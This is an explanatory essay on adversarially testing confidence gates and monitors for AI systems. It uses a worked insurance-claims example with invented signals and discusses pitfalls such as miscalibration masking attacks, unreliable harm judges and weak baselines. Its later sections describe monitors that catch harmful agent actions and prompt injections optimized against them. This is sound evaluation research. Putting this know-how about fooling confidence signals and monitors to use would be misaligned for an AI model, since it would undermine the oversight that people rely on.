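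Testers should compare the gate with accepting everything, referring everything and referring the same share of cases at random. Pishehvar and colleagues did this for a system in which a small model passes uncertain mathematics questions to a larger one. When the system used semantic entropy to choose which 56% of questions to pass on, it got 52.8% right, compared with 43.5% when it chose the same share at random and 48.4% when the large model answered everything. But measuring entropy took ten answers from the small model per question. By their estimate, the whole system cost 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for the large model alone.

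On a set of synthetic arithmetic questions, even a perfect choice of which questions to pass to the large model would have raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points over always using that model. No signal could have improved accuracy much on these questions, so it makes sense to calculate this maximum before testing any.

### An example with two tied signals

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to answer questions about scanned claims, and the system is right 80% of the time. A gate accepts an answer if its confidence signal is high enough and otherwise sends the claim to a clerk. Two invented signals, J and K, both have a benign AUROC of 0.921. The company sets each signal's threshold so that the gate accepts 10% of wrong answers. With either signal, the gate then accepts 76% of right answers. Out of 1,000 claims, it accepts 611 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the selective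 risk is 3.2%.

The company expects some claimants to alter their scans by up to 4/255. To pass against changes of that size, the gate must refer at most 60% of claims, and at most 8% of the answers it accepts can be wrong. In the false-acceptance test, the attack raises the signal on wrong answers. In the forced-abstention test, it lowers the signal on every answer. The table's AUROC and selective risk come from the false-acceptance test, and its referrals from the forced-abstention test.

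| Budget | AUROC, J | AUROC, K | Selective risk, J | Selective risk, K | Claims referred, J | Claims referred, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 37% | 37% |
| 2/255 | 0.898 | 0.839 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 56% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 0.871 | 0.714 | 5.8% | 13.3% | 75% | 49% |
| 8/255 | 0.802 | 0.389 | 9.3% | 22.1% | 96% | 62% |

(The scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 2 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Each 1/255 of budget can raise J by 0.1 or lower it by 0.3, and can raise K by 0.3 or lower it by 0.1.)

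Signal J is harder to raise than K but easier to lower. An attack that raised the signal on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones at the same time would not have revealed this difference, because both signals would have an AUROC of 0.611 at 4/255. At 8/255, the gate with K does worse than no gate, since 22.1% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers.

At the company's chosen budget, J passes the test for errors but refers too many claims, and K does the reverse. Comparing their costs helps to decide between them. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a clerk's review costs $5, accepting 1,000 claims without review costs $20,000 and sending them all to clerks costs $5,000. Either gate costs about $3,850 if nobody alters a scan. If every claimant with a wrong answer alters the scan by 4/255 to get that answer accepted, the cost rises to about $5,540 with J and $10,830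 with K.

Both gates then cost more than having clerks review every claim, but most claimants are honest. If attackers' claims are otherwise like everyone else's, the gate with J is cheaper than full review as long as attackers submit less than about 68% of claims. For K, the limit is about 17%. The company should therefore prefer J, but it shouldn't relax the pass mark that J missed. It could put repeated referrals from the same claimant in a separate queue, so that one person can't delay everyone else, and then repeat the forced-abstention test on the whole system. If J still fails, clerks should keep reviewing every claim.

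None of these results would justify using J to choose among 1,000 candidate answers, because the company hasn't checked its highest scores.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A badly calibrated confidence signal can look robust because it interferes with the attack's search. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on a DeBERTa model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The attack replaces words, keeping the changes that lower the model's confidence in the right label, and it reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 17.8%. The researchers then divided the model's raw scores by a small constant, which made it almost 100% confident in every prediction without changing any of them. Under the same attack, accuracy was now 54.4%. Most word changes no longer had a measurable effect on confidence, so the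 search could not identify which ones were helping.

The overconfident model was still vulnerable. When the researchers used a recalibrated copy of it to search for attacks and gave the resulting reviews to the original, its accuracy fell back to 17.8%. The same happened with a model that had become overconfident through a published adversarial training method. Its accuracy under attack was 56.5% before recalibration and 18.4% after.

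Ordinary recalibration doesn't always expose the problem. After recalibration, an underconfident version of the model still had 31.5% accuracy under an attack that introduces spelling errors. When Raina and colleagues instead chose the rescaling constant that made the attack most effective, accuracy fell to 22.0%, close to the original model's 20.1%. These experiments used older text classifiers, but the check is simple enough to apply to any signal. Rescaling a signal without changing the order of its scores can't change how well it would rank items under the best possible attack. If a real attack does much more damage after rescaling, the signal held up earlier partly because the attack's search was weak.

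Testers who attack language models often use a second model to judge whether an attack succeeded, which is another source of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. Four other judges often performed close to chance on a balanced selection of these responses. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling seemed to be the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives.

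Overestimating an attack can lead to a false pass. Testers who stop at the first response the judge flags may never find a real failure, and they may choose the wrong attack for later tests. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful request and multiplying the attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. People rated only flagged responses, so the study can't show how many successful attacks the first judge missed. Testers should have people check some unflagged responses too. Agreement between judges can't replace these human checks, because on some requests the judges agreed almost completely and were wrong.

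Weak baselines can make a signal look better than it is. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in the two runs on arithmetic questions. Pishehvar and colleagues also scored each question by its number of digits and operations, without using a model, and got 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, entropy scored 0.871 and a similar measure of difficulty scored only 0.649. Entropy scored about equally well on both datasets, and only the baseline shows that it added something on GSM8K. A signal that mostly tracks how hard a question looks would probably be easy to manipulate by rewording the question.

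A baseline can also be too strong if it uses the result it is supposed to predict. For example, a baseline might estimate a question's difficulty from how often the model fails on similar questions, and mistakenly include the model's result on that question. The same leak would give a confidence signal an excellent AUROC in the test but leave it useless afterwards. Very small tests are also misleading. In a pilot with 15 questions, Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.857 for token confidence, but with 96 questions they measured 0.431 and 0.433.

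### Larger budgets and closed systems

A pass applies only to the budgets and attacks in the test. A gate that passes at 4/255 may still fail at 5/255, and a test with 1,000 candidates can't rule out a problem at N = 10,000. Certificates have the same limit. A new version of the model or the gate needs a new test, because its scores may respond differently to the same changes.

White-box results can be too pessimistic for a closed system, where attackers see neither weights nor gradients. They may even lead testers to choose the wrong signal, since two signals that fail together under white-box attack can differ when attackers can only query the system. Testers should therefore choose between signals mainly by using tests that match the access they expect attackers to have. White-box results are still worth reporting as an estimate of the damage if the weights leak or attackers find a good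 substitute model.

### Current practice

Some developers already run parts of this protocol. According to Griffin and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported tests of their monitors in recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In these tests, a team generates examples of an AI agent trying to do something harmful and measures how many the monitor misses. This is closest to the test for false acceptance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a broader framework for assessing which agents a monitor covers, whether they can break it or hide attacks from it, and whether an attack can get past human reviewers after the monitor has flagged it.

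*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing monitors that check an agent's actions. The attacker knows the monitor's rules and optimizes against them. Testers measure how many attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does compared with an undefended one, and how often it asks a person for approval. The protocol also sets the interpretation in advance. If almost no optimized attacks succeed, these monitors are a real improvement on earlier defences, but if many succeed, the earlier reported figures did not measure security.

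The evidence is better for individual steps than for the protocol as a whole. Gui and colleagues' check of the highest scores worked well on benchmark answers, but they did not test it on failures in a deployed product. Griffin and colleagues consider it an open problem how to justify using a measured miss rate as evidence about deployment, since real dangerous behaviour may look different from the testers' examples.

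To find out whether the protocol predicts failures, developers would have to record test results for many systems and compare them with the systems' later failures. The failures that matter most are wrong answers that the gate accepted, which are hard to count because nobody looked at them again. To estimate how common they are, developers would also need people to check a random sample of accepted answers.
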